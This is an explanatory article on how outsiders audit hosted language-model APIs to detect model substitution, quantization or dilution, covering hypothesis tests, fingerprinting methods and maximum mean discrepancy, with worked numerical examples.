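# Auditing hosted model APIs: how outsiders test which model is being served, and where the tests fail

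## What an audit tests and what an outsider can see

A hosted model API lets software send text to an AI language model over the internet and get text back. The company that runs the model, the provider, keeps it on its own computers. A customer sends a prompt, the name of the model they want and perhaps a few settings, and the provider returns an answer and charges by its length. The customer has no access to the model itself, a large file of numbers called weights, so they have to rely on the provider's claim that the named model wrote the answer. An audit tests that claim from outside.

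People who build on a model's answers need to know which model produced them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, imagine a researcher who picks a model for its advertised abilities and unknowingly analyses the output of a weaker one. Benchmark scores collected through a third-party API are also misleading if the API serves a different model from the one it names. Later measurement studies have reported deceptive model claims on the market.

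How much an outsider can check depends first on who holds the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish them for download, so any company with enough hardware can sell access. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 37 endpoints (an endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model) selling two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, who sells access directly or through a few large partners. OpenAI's models, for example, became available on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock in June 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Smaller resellers, often called relays or gateways, also take requests for closed models and claim to pass them on, so their customers have to trust the relay as well as the developer.

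### Why a single answer proves little

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. For any prompt, the model therefore has an output distribution, which gives the probability of every answer it could give. Each request returns one draw from that distribution.

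Several settings change how the model samples each token. Temperature (T) divides every logit before the softmax, so a token with logit ℓ has a probability proportional to exp(ℓ/T). If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the answers vary less. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. In the same example at T = 1, setting p = 0.8 keeps the first two tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms (logprobs). A probability of 0.60 has a logprob of −0.51, and the logprobs of all the tokens in an answer add up to the log probability of the whole answer.

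A mismatch between two answers is weak evidence that they came from different models, even with greedy decoding, which should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt. Auditors therefore compare distributions of answers instead. Cai and colleagues tested greedy decoding with two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, sending 100 prompts to commercial services and to copies on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, and the researchers attribute this to GPU arithmetic that is not fully repeatable and to differences between providers' software. OpenAI used to offer a "seed" setting that was meant to make repeated requests agree, but its reference page *Create chat completion* now marks the setting as deprecated and states that "determinism is not guaranteed".

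### Two questions

An auditor can test whether the endpoint serves the claimed model (identity) or whether it behaves as it did last month (behavioural consistency). To test identity, the auditor needs a reference, meaning outputs or weights that they can trust to belong to the claimed model. A consistency test needs only a record of the endpoint's own earlier answers.

The two results can disagree. A provider that has substituted a cheaper model since the day it opened would pass a consistency check every month. An endpoint can also change a good deal without any substitution. OpenAI's model name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company moved it to a new version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. In February it made its serving software for GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights, a kind of change that can still shift outputs slightly.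 In September it fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Customers might well want to know about all three changes.

### The test, with numbers

Cai and colleagues write the identity question as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint gives it. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps until the data speak strongly against it, is an honest provider:

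H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x in the user's usual mix

H₁: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for at least some of those prompts

For the consistency question, last month's Q takes the place of P.

Suppose the claimed model, asked to name a colour, answers "blue" half the time. An auditor asks the endpoint 100 times and counts 62 blues. The p-value is the probability that an honest endpoint, one serving the claimed model, would produce a count at least this far from 50, which here is about 2%. Suppose the auditor decided beforehand to flag any endpoint with a p-value below 5%, which here means a count of 39 or fewer or of 61 or more. An honest endpoint produces such a count by chance about 3.5% of the time, and this is the test's false-alarm rate. Someone who tests 40 honest endpoints this way should expect to wrongly flag one or two of them.

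Power is the probability that an audit flags an endpoint that serves a substitute model. It depends on how the substitute behaves and how often the provider uses it. If the substitute says "blue" 65% of the time, about 83% of audits detect it. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the share of blues rises from 50% to 51.5%, and power drops to about 4%, barely above the false-alarm rate. A pass is then almost no evidence against substitution. A p-value of 2% also doesn't mean a 98% probability of cheating, because that probability depends on how common cheating is.

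Real auditors do not know the honest figure of 50% and have to estimate it from reference samples. In one procedure that Cai and colleagues describe, the auditor measures the gap between the endpoint's answers and the reference answers, then shuffles the two sets together many times, remeasuring the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the original gap.

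### What counts as honest

Taken literally, H₀ is false for many endpoints that do serve the claimed model. Providers choose their own default temperature and cutoffs, add system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text), and apply penalties that discourage repeated tokens. Mei and colleagues found that the model developer's own endpoint applied such a penalty. Of the 37 endpoints in their study, eight served weights stored in 4 bits, six ignored the temperature the customer asked for, and two inserted a system prompt.

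To protect honest providers, an auditor can test a composite null hypothesis. The auditor defines a set C of legitimate ways to serve the claimed model, and H₀ is that at least one configuration in C could have produced the answers. This reduces the test's power, because a substitute that resembles any member of C passes.

Researchers disagree about what C should include. Cai and colleagues treat quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, as a form of substitution. Mei and colleagues include 8-bit and 4-bit copies in their legitimate set, although they left real 4-bit endpoints out of the group they used to check for false alarms. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, fix the decoding settings and count any observable deviation against the provider. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*,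 leave out changes of temperature, decoding or reasoning effort, arguing that a gateway charging by the token earns nothing extra from them. The same 4-bit endpoint could therefore count as fraud under one definition but not another. The answer should depend on what the provider advertised, which no test on the outputs can determine.

### What a provider might serve instead

The most obvious substitute is a smaller model from the same family, such as Llama-3.1-70B in place of Llama-3.1-405B. It needs far fewer chips and shares much of the larger model's style. A provider could also substitute a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, which costs less to run than its size suggests because it uses only part of its weights for each token.

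A quantized copy is the same model with its weights rounded, typically to 8 or 4 bits. It takes less memory, often runs faster and keeps most of the original's ability, so it is the easiest substitution for a provider to hide and to defend.

A provider's motive is harder to infer when it serves a model's previous release. Mei and colleagues test Qwen3.6-27B as a stand-in for Qwen3.8-27B and count older releases among the typically cheaper options. But two models of equal size should cost about the same to run, so the provider may just have been slow to upgrade.

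A fine-tuned copy is the claimed model after further training on other data. Cai and colleagues suggest that a provider might serve one innocently, to balance load, by rerouting some requests to a variant with spare capacity when the requested version is busy. Zhu and colleagues worry about more harmful changes, including fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour and hidden system prompts with a similar effect. The crudest swap is to serve an unrelated model from another developer, probably because it is cheaper.

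Any of these can answer all of the requests or only some. If R is the substitute's output distribution and ρ the share of requests that it answers, the customer sees a mixture:

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR

At ρ = 0 the provider is honest, and at ρ = 1 every answer comes from a substitute model. Values in between mean partial substitution, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin call dilution. Mei and colleagues consider small values of ρ the economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most of its answers stay genuine.

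### Careless, cost-cutting and adaptive providers

Zhu and colleagues mention operators who misconfigure part of their system without realising it. Such a fault often affects every request in the same way, and nobody is trying to hide it, so an auditor with enough samples has a fair chance of finding it.

A cost-cutting provider substitutes another model on purpose but treats auditors like any other user. The substitute and the value of ρ it chooses determine how hard the substitution is to detect, and the arithmetic of the colour example applies directly.

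An adaptive provider treats requests that look like tests differently from the rest. Zhu and colleagues model this by letting the substituted share vary with the prompt and the customer's past requests, so there is no single ρ to estimate. An auditor may then reach the wrong conclusion even with flawless statistics, because the answers collected do not represent what ordinary customers receive. Zhu and colleagues therefore want audit prompts that are indistinguishable from everyday traffic. A failed audit cannot separate the three kinds of provider either, because it shows only that two distributions differ, not why.

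### What the auditor has to work with

In a text-only audit, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. This works on every API, and it does not require the weights if the auditor has a trusted source of reference answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's official API as the reference and tests a relay against it. This can expose a dishonest relay but cannot check the developer, whose own API is the reference. For a closed model sold by its developer, an outsider is mostly left with the consistency question.

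Token probabilities make a substitute much easier to detect. In the colour example, audits using 100 text answers still missed the substitute 17% of the time, while a single response listing the probabilities of the most likely tokens would show 0.65 instead of the expected 0.50. Cai and colleagues surveyed which providers returned these probabilities in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave up to 20 alternatives for each token, while Anyscale, Hugging Face and Google's Vertex AI gave five. Together and Cohere returned the probability of the chosen token only, and Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none.

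Since then the newest closed models have become less open. OpenAI's reference page still describes a setting for up to 20 alternatives, though support differs by model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model supports neither logprobs nor custom values of temperature and top-p. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not mention logprobs. The evidence on the models in between comes from users. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they reported getting logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, though some requests for two or more alternatives failed with server errors. They also reported that the API refused logprobs for other models in the GPT-5 series.

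Google appears to be moving in a similar direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for the Gemini API on Vertex AI in July 2025. Users in a later thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of those models returned logprobs, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are customers' reports, and a company can quickly reverse such a change. The March 2025 entries for the other providers may also be out of date.

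Withdrawing the feature is not in itself evidence of substitution. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of logits through another API setting, several large providers removed or restricted that setting, which made their models harder to copy as well as harder to audit.

A local copy of the weights gives the auditor a better reference, though it doesn't change what the endpoint returns. The auditor can generate as many reference answers as the hardware allows. More usefully, the auditor can run a returned answer through the local model and compute the probability the claimed model would have assigned to each token, even when the API returned only plain text. This is possible only with open-weight models.

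The last level is possible only if the provider is willing to set it up. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor whose hardware can verify the software and weights running inside. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

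## Recognising a model from its answers

When an API returns only text, an auditor has to recognise the claimed model from distinctive patterns in its answers, which researchers call fingerprints. Checking a fingerprint can take one question or several hundred. Fingerprints are best at detecting a substitute model from a different developer, and most miss a quantized copy of the claimed model.

### Asking the model its name

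Developers usually train a chat model to state its name and its maker, so the simplest check is to ask. The auditor sends questions such as "Who are you?" and "Who developed you?" and searches the replies for the names of known models and companies. Cai and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-72B, and on an 8-bit copy of each. They questioned each version 500 times.

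The replies gave only the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked directly how many parameters a model had or how many bits its weights used, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Often the model refused or made up a figure. A model cannot inspect its own weights, so it can only repeat what it learned in training, and a quantized copy has had the same training as the original. If a provider served Llama-3.1-8B in place of the 70B model, the smaller model would also truthfully identify itself as Llama.

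A provider's hidden instructions can change the name a model gives. When Cai and colleagues put the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in front of the questions to Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, the check identified them much less often. A few replies contradicted the instruction ("I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI"), but an auditor can't count on that. If an honest provider tells the claimed model to act as a shop assistant called Max, the model will probably give that name and fail the check. The name a model gives is therefore almost no evidence of honesty if it is right, and at most a reason to test further if it is wrong.

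### Benchmark scores

An auditor can send questions with known answers and compare the endpoint's score with the claimed model's, since renaming a model does not change its ability. This test detects large downgrades well. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, Llama-3-70B scored 78% on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and Llama-3-8B scored 63%. On a sample of 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 3 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is easy to detect. If the smaller model answers only one request in ten, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, and 200 questions are too few to detect it.

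Quantized copies score almost the same as the originals. Cai and colleagues ran five models and their 8-bit copies on four benchmarks at a temperature of 0.5. The MMLU scores, with the standard deviation between repeated runs, were:

| Model | Original | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.76 ± 0.18 | 62.30 ± 0.19 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.17 ± 0.14 | 77.84 ± 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.86 ± 0.12 | 71.89 ± 0.12 |
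| Qwen2-72B | 82.17 ± 0.12 | 81.99 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.12 ± 0.19 | 58.70 ± 0.18 |

The copy of Gemma did marginally better than the original. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the quantized Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% and the original scored 29.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3-8B lost nearly 4 points when quantized, but the original's score varied by 4.7 points from run to run.

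Cai and colleagues conclude that quantized models are nearly indistinguishable from the originals on benchmarks, though their MMLU figures are a little more encouraging. The score gap between Llama-3-8B and its quantized copy is about two and a half times the variation between runs, so an auditor who knew the reference score exactly and ran the whole benchmark once would detect the copy about four times in five, at a 5% false-alarm rate. But that holds only if nothing else differs between the endpoint and the reference. Cai and colleagues produced their MMLU runs by sampling from each model's probabilities for the answer letters, which removes nearly every other source of variation, whereas an outsider's results also depend on the provider's system prompt and question formatting.

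A model's accuracy depends on its temperature, so if the provider doesn't disclose that setting, a slightly low score could come from a weaker model or a higher temperature. A test whose null hypothesis allows any plausible temperature can easily miss a quantized copy of the model. Benchmark questions are also public, so a provider can recognise them and change how it responds.

### Style classifiers

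Models also differ in their choice of words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on texts it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers traced the signal mainly to how often each model uses particular words. Much of the signal remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so it doesn't depend only on surface wording.

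Models of the same family are harder to tell apart. Cai and colleagues cite about 98% accuracy for Sun's method on different models, but only about 80% on larger and smaller models of the same series. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) helps explain the drop. It found that models of the same family usually have similar word frequencies, parts of speech and sentence structure. These patterns also change somewhat with the kind of text, so a classifier trained on essays may do worse on customer emails.

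The method failed on quantized copies. Cai and colleagues took four models, made two 8-bit versions of each in different number formats, and generated 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from every version. They trained classifiers on top of four language models to distinguish each original from each of its copies. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what random guessing would give.

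The texts may still differ slightly in style. Each accuracy comes from 2,000 test texts, so chance moves it by about 1.1 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a true accuracy of 52%. A classifier that weak would be of little use on a single answer, but it would label 52% of the copy's answers as quantized, against 48% of the original's, and an auditor with 2,000 answers from an endpoint would detect that difference about 97% of the time.

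### Questions chosen to separate models

A classifier for ordinary text has to cope with whatever the model writes about, so another approach is to choose the questions. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, describes a tool for identifying which model runs inside an application. They chose eight questions that bring out consistent differences between models.

Someone using LLMmap sends the eight questions and pairs each answer with its question. An embedding model turns these texts into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. A second network combines the eight pairs into one list, the fingerprint. The researchers trained this network on answers from known models to place fingerprints of the same model close together and those of different models far apart. The user then picks the known model whose stored fingerprint is nearest to the new one. *Beyond QA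 Matching* (2026) reran the released code with each answer cut to 650 characters and got a fingerprint of 384 numbers.

Pasquini and colleagues report that LLMmap's eight questions identify 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. Later tests gave weaker results. *Beyond QA Matching* reran LLMmap on 22 derived models, and it ranked the right parent first for only 5 of them and among the top three for 11. For *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues added 16 newer models to LLMmap's library, then tested endpoints known to serve those models. In five cases the nearest fingerprint belonged to a different model. When they varied the system prompt and temperature and added retrieved documents, as real applications do, LLMmap raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 trials where the model had not been substituted and missed 14 of 60 substitutions. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and Fang and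 colleagues used LLMmap's network as Pasquini's team had released it, which may have put it at a disadvantage on newer models.

LLMmap also ignores some differences by design. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLIPS* that developers want fingerprints that can find stolen copies of their models, so a good fingerprint should survive quantization, fine-tuning and a new system prompt. An auditor often wants to detect those same changes. When Richardeau and colleagues tested LLMmap on models whose safety training had been disabled by editing the weights, it generally identified them as the originals.

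Every model gets the same eight questions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, calls this approach untargeted and contrasts it with targeted methods, which look for preset answers that only one model and its descendants reproduce. *TRAP* (2024), by Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, describes a targeted method that asks for a random three-digit string. The method uses the reference model's weights to search for a suffix, text added to the request, that makes the reference model reply with a chosen number, such as 314. Other models still pick a number more or less at random. A model that picked evenly among the thousand possible strings would answer 314 by chance once in a thousand tries, so a single answer can be strong evidence.

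Searching for the suffix requires the model's weights, so TRAP is restricted to open-weight models unless the developer runs the search. The suffix also looks nothing like a normal request, so a provider could recognise it and refuse to answer, or pass it to the genuine model.

### Facts that a model only just knows

For each claimed model, Fang and colleagues write a new set of ordinary-looking questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge. In a comparison of four models, the reference repeated its answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. Common facts are no use because most models know them, and the other models matched the reference's answers 78% to 96% of the time. Very obscure facts also fail because the reference guesses, and it agreed with its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. Some of the repeated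 answers are wrong, which can help because other models have no particular reason to make the same mistake.

To build the test, the auditor asks the reference to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 subjects, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and drug half-lives. Each fact becomes a sentence with a gap, for example "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C." The reference fills it in once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7. The auditor keeps the question only if all three answers agree, within 3 °C for a boiling point and exactly for a chromosome count. GPT-5.4 consistently answers 126 °C to the example question. The auditor usually also drops any question that Qwen3.5-9B, a small, cheap model, answers the same way.

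Next, the auditor asks the reference every question again to see how often it contradicts its stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because that count might be low by chance, the auditor uses an upper confidence bound of about 4.4%, the contradiction rate at which three or fewer contradictions would occur only 1% of the time. The relay then gets the same 224 questions, on which an honest relay would typically produce about three mismatches. If the relay's true mismatch rate were 4.4%, it would produce 16 or more mismatches about 4% of the time, so 16 is the smallest count that the auditor flags at the 5% level.

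In March 2026, Fang and colleagues ran this procedure on 16 commercial endpoints, substituting each model for the others. They counted only the 155 swaps in which the substitute was from the same price band or a cheaper one. The test caught all 155 and flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints. In September they built new question sets for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and again had no false alarms. These 44 honest trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6%. Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, costs about $0.67 in API fees. Hidden instructions also affect this test less than they affect identity questions. When the researchers told 15 other models "You are Claude Opus 4.6", all of them answered the factual questions as before.

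The wide margin that keeps honest relays from failing the test also lets quantized copies pass. All nine endpoints that served quantized copies of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 passed, although a stricter question-by-question comparison detected small differences between four of them and the full-precision reference. Fang and colleagues count the nine passes in the method's favour because they regard quantization as a legitimate way to serve a model, but all nine would be misses under Cai and colleagues' definition of substitution.

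Partial substitution can also stay below the auditor's threshold. If a substitute that disagrees with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40% of the questions answers 5% of requests, the expected mismatch rate rises only from 1.3% to about 3.2%, and the threshold is 7.1%. To detect such cases, Fang and colleagues use a more sensitive test that sends every batch of questions twice and compares each batch with the reference's own record. When they tested it by replaying stored answers, it reached 95% power once cheap substitutes answered 15% to 34% of requests, or once substitutes of the same class answered 22% to 55%.

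False alarms occurred under some conditions. A system prompt that asked for approximate answers raised the mismatch rate of a genuine Kimi-K2 endpoint to 20%, and the endpoint failed the test. The questions also become less reliable over time. GLM-5's answers differed from 4.2% of its stored answers in March and 16.5% in September, so an auditor using the old set would have flagged the official endpoint.

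### Asking for something random

Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and their biases differ from model to model. Richardeau and colleagues ask a model for a random sequence of 500 words, each chosen from a pair such as "car" and "sun". They convert the reply into zeros and ones and compute 57 statistics, 31 of them from a suite that the US standards agency NIST published for testing random-number generators. A classifier trained on 300 sequences from every known configuration then identifies the most likely source. In most positions the model strongly prefers one of the two words, so the order depends more on the model than on random sampling.

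The FLIPS method was tested on 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, with configurations differing in temperature, system prompt or quantization. With 32 requests, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained for the task, reached 33% at best. FLIPS is one of the few text-only methods that can often recognise a quantized copy. In one comparison at temperature 1.0, it recognised the 4-bit versions 87% of the time and the 8-bit versions 61%.

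The first version of the paper claimed 96.2% accuracy with eight requests, but the authors withdrew that figure after other researchers found an error in the data. When a statistic was undefined for a sequence, the code filled the gap with the average for that configuration, computed before separating training data from test data. The filled-in number therefore revealed the correct answer. Without the leak, the original method was right 24.6% of the time, and an improved version reaches 60.1% with eight requests.

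*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests models using one-word answers. Bruckner uses ten requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, a random colour or a favourite number, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He sends each of the 40 combinations up to 30 times at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off, and counts how often each answer comes back. When he asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

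To compare two sets of answers, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For output distributions P and Q, let M be their average, M = (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose that three models pick a number with these probabilities:

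| Answer | Claimed model | Close substitute | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 57 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

For the claimed model and the unrelated one, the averaged distribution M assigns probabilities of 0.35 to 42, 0.15 to 37, 0.10 to 57 and 0.40 to 47. The sum for the claimed model is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 log₂ 2 + 0.2 log₂ 2, or about 0.76. The sum for the unrelated model is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.8 log₂ 2, or about 0.64. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.70. The same calculation for the close substitute gives 0.0075.

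With only 15 sampled answers from each side, two sets from the same model would diverge by about 0.05 on average. A divergence of 0.70 is easy to distinguish from that sampling noise, but one of 0.0075 is too small to detect. To catch the close substitute four times in five with this question alone, the auditor would need roughly 460 answers from each side.

Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, for $34.44 in total. He averaged the divergence over all the cells. The median divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models. An auditor rejects the claimed model when the divergence exceeds a chosen limit. A lower limit catches more substitutes but also flags more endpoints that serve the claimed model. The equal error rate is the error rate at the limit where missed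 substitutes and false alarms are equally common. It was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 9.5% with 16 cells (240 one-word answers), 10.6% with eight cells and 23.3% with one.

With an error rate of 7.3%, an auditor checking 100 endpoints, 10 of which served substitutes, would flag about nine of the substitutes and about seven honest endpoints. Real audits would probably do worse, because Bruckner's honest cases compare two halves of one collection. When he took the reference from a different provider of the same model, the chance that a random impostor scored as more distant than a random honest endpoint fell from 97% to 88%. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the same model at two providers differed by more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. He treats those ten as possible anomalies, but they could equally mean that the fingerprint is sensitive to harmless differences in serving software.

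Bruckner's substitutes are mostly unrelated models, so his error rates do not measure how well the test detects a quantized copy, though he argues that quantization should shift the distributions too. He also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, because their one-word replies do not come directly from the distribution he wants to sample.

### Choosing from a list and checking one claim

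LLMmap and FLIPS identify a model by comparing the endpoint with a list of known models and picking the best match. KBF and Bruckner's main test are used for verification, where the auditor compares the endpoint only with the claimed model and checks whether the difference is too large for an honest provider.

Identification accuracy is usually reported on the assumption that the true model is on the auditor's list of known models. But a provider can serve a model that no auditor has catalogued, such as a private fine-tuned copy, a new release or an unusual quantization. A rule that picks the nearest match will still name one of the listed models. If the provider serves a modified copy of the claimed model, the nearest match may well be the claimed model itself, and the endpoint would then pass the audit.

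Richardeau and colleagues tried to solve this by letting FLIPS answer "unseen". They removed 10% of the configurations from the training data, then tested FLIPS on the full set. It labelled 41% of the missing configurations as unseen, and only 23% of the samples it labelled unseen really were. Most failures involved configurations that closely resembled a known one. In 91% of the unseen cases, the best match on the list differed from the true configuration in just one respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved when every missing configuration differed from all the known ones in at least two respects.

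The verdict also depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose an auditor accepts an endpoint whenever the claimed model is the nearest match, as Fang and colleagues did with LLMmap. Adding several close relatives of the claimed model increases false alarms, because small differences in serving can make an honest endpoint match one of them more closely. If the list omits them, a provider that serves one of them is more likely to pass. An accuracy of 95% on 42 models is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another list.

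Verification doesn't require the auditor to know what the substitute might be. A trusted reference and a good estimate of how much honest endpoints vary are enough to control the false-alarm rate, but not the chance of detecting a substitute. KBF's 155 detections show how it performs against 16 particular models, but its nine passes for quantized copies show that it can do much worse against other substitutes. Researchers have also fine-tuned cheaper models to imitate fingerprints.

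If an endpoint fails verification, the customer will want to know which model is answering instead, so a list of candidate models becomes useful again. Fang and colleagues can estimate the share of requests going to a substitute, but only if the true substitute is among their candidates. Bruckner tried to identify each model's family from its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for guessing. He misidentified a version of Llama 3.3 that Nvidia had trained further, because its answers were closer to those of Qwen models, from a different developer, than to those of any other Llama in his collection.

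## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same model

Bruckner's test depends on answers that repeat. If an auditor asks for a paragraph instead of a number, two requests to the same model will almost never return the same text, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two samples will be close to 1 even if one model wrote both. But paragraphs are closer to what customers pay for, and each one carries far more information about the model than a single word. To use them, an auditor needs a distance measure that also counts similar answers as close, even when they aren't identical.

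In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test on such a measure, which they borrowed from statistics. The test checks identity or consistency, depending on which reference the auditor uses. In the summer of 2024 they used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints and flagged 11.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The auditor chooses m prompts, a maximum answer length of L tokens and one set of decoding settings. Each request uses one of the prompts, picked at random, and the auditor stops after collecting N answers from the endpoint and N from the reference. With 25 prompts and N = 250, each prompt gets about ten answers from each source.

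Next comes a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. Let p and p′ be two independent answers from the reference distribution P, and q and q′ two independent answers from the endpoint's distribution Q. Then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

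where E means the average over all the answers the models could give. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is 0. If the endpoint's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the reference's, the total is positive. Gao and colleagues set the similarity of answers to different prompts to zero, so only answers to the same prompt affect the result.

The auditor has samples instead of full distributions, so the estimate replaces each average with an average over the collected pairs:

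estimate = [sum of k over reference pairs + sum of k over endpoint pairs] / N(N − 1) − 2 × [sum of k over mixed pairs] / N²

Within each set the sum takes every pair in both orders and never pairs an answer with itself.

Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, after padding the shorter answer with a blank token. It is the complement of the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. Dividing the count by L puts it between 0 and 1 and does not affect the test.

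### Four answers, worked by hand

Suppose the auditor has two answers to the same prompt from the reference, "a b c" and "a b d", and two from the endpoint, "a x c" and "a x d".

The two reference answers match each other at two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four mixed pairs, each with one reference answer and one endpoint answer, match at two, one, one and two positions, an average of 1.5. The estimate is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, or 1/3 after dividing by the answer length of 3. The endpoint's second word differed from the reference's both times, which looks suspicious.

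To get a p-value, the auditor pools the four answers and recomputes the estimate for every way of splitting them into two pairs. If one model wrote all four, the real split is no more special than the others. There are three:

| One group | Other group | Matches within the groups | Average match between them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c, a b d | a x c, a x d | 2 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a b c, a x c | a b d, a x d | 2 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
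| a b c, a x d | a b d, a x c | 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 |

Two of the three splits give an estimate of at least 1, so p is 2/3. The split in the middle row sorts the answers by their last word just as neatly as the real one sorts them by their second. (The true distance is never negative, but an estimate from a small sample can be.)

With four answers, p cannot be lower than 1/3, because there are only three ways to split them into two pairs. Three answers from each side allow 10 splits, which is still too few for p to fall below 5%, but four from each side allow 35, which is enough.

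Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the auditor shuffles the answers at random instead. This permutation procedure needs only the answers already collected, so it suits an auditor whose reference is another paid API.

An auditor who can run the reference model freely can instead simulate the test, as Gao and colleagues do for most of their results. They draw both sets of N answers from the reference, compute the estimate, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 30 of the 1,000 estimates are at least as large as the one for the endpoint, p is 3%. The permutation procedure had similar power in a smaller check with two models and 100 shuffles per test.

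### Why the kernel should ignore some differences

The Hamming kernel has a simple interpretation. Write Pᵢ(v) for the probability that the reference has token v at position i, and Qᵢ(v) for the same probability at the endpoint. An answer from each side will match at position i with probability Σ Pᵢ(v)Qᵢ(v), and two reference answers will match there with probability Σ Pᵢ(v)². Putting these into the definition and adding up the positions gives

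MMD(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

The test therefore depends only on how often each token occurs at each position and ignores which tokens occur together. If the claimed model answers "hot tea" half the time and "iced coffee" the other half, while a substitute splits its answers equally between "hot coffee" and "iced tea", the two models have the same word frequencies at each position. The distance between them is exactly zero, so the test cannot distinguish them with any number of samples.

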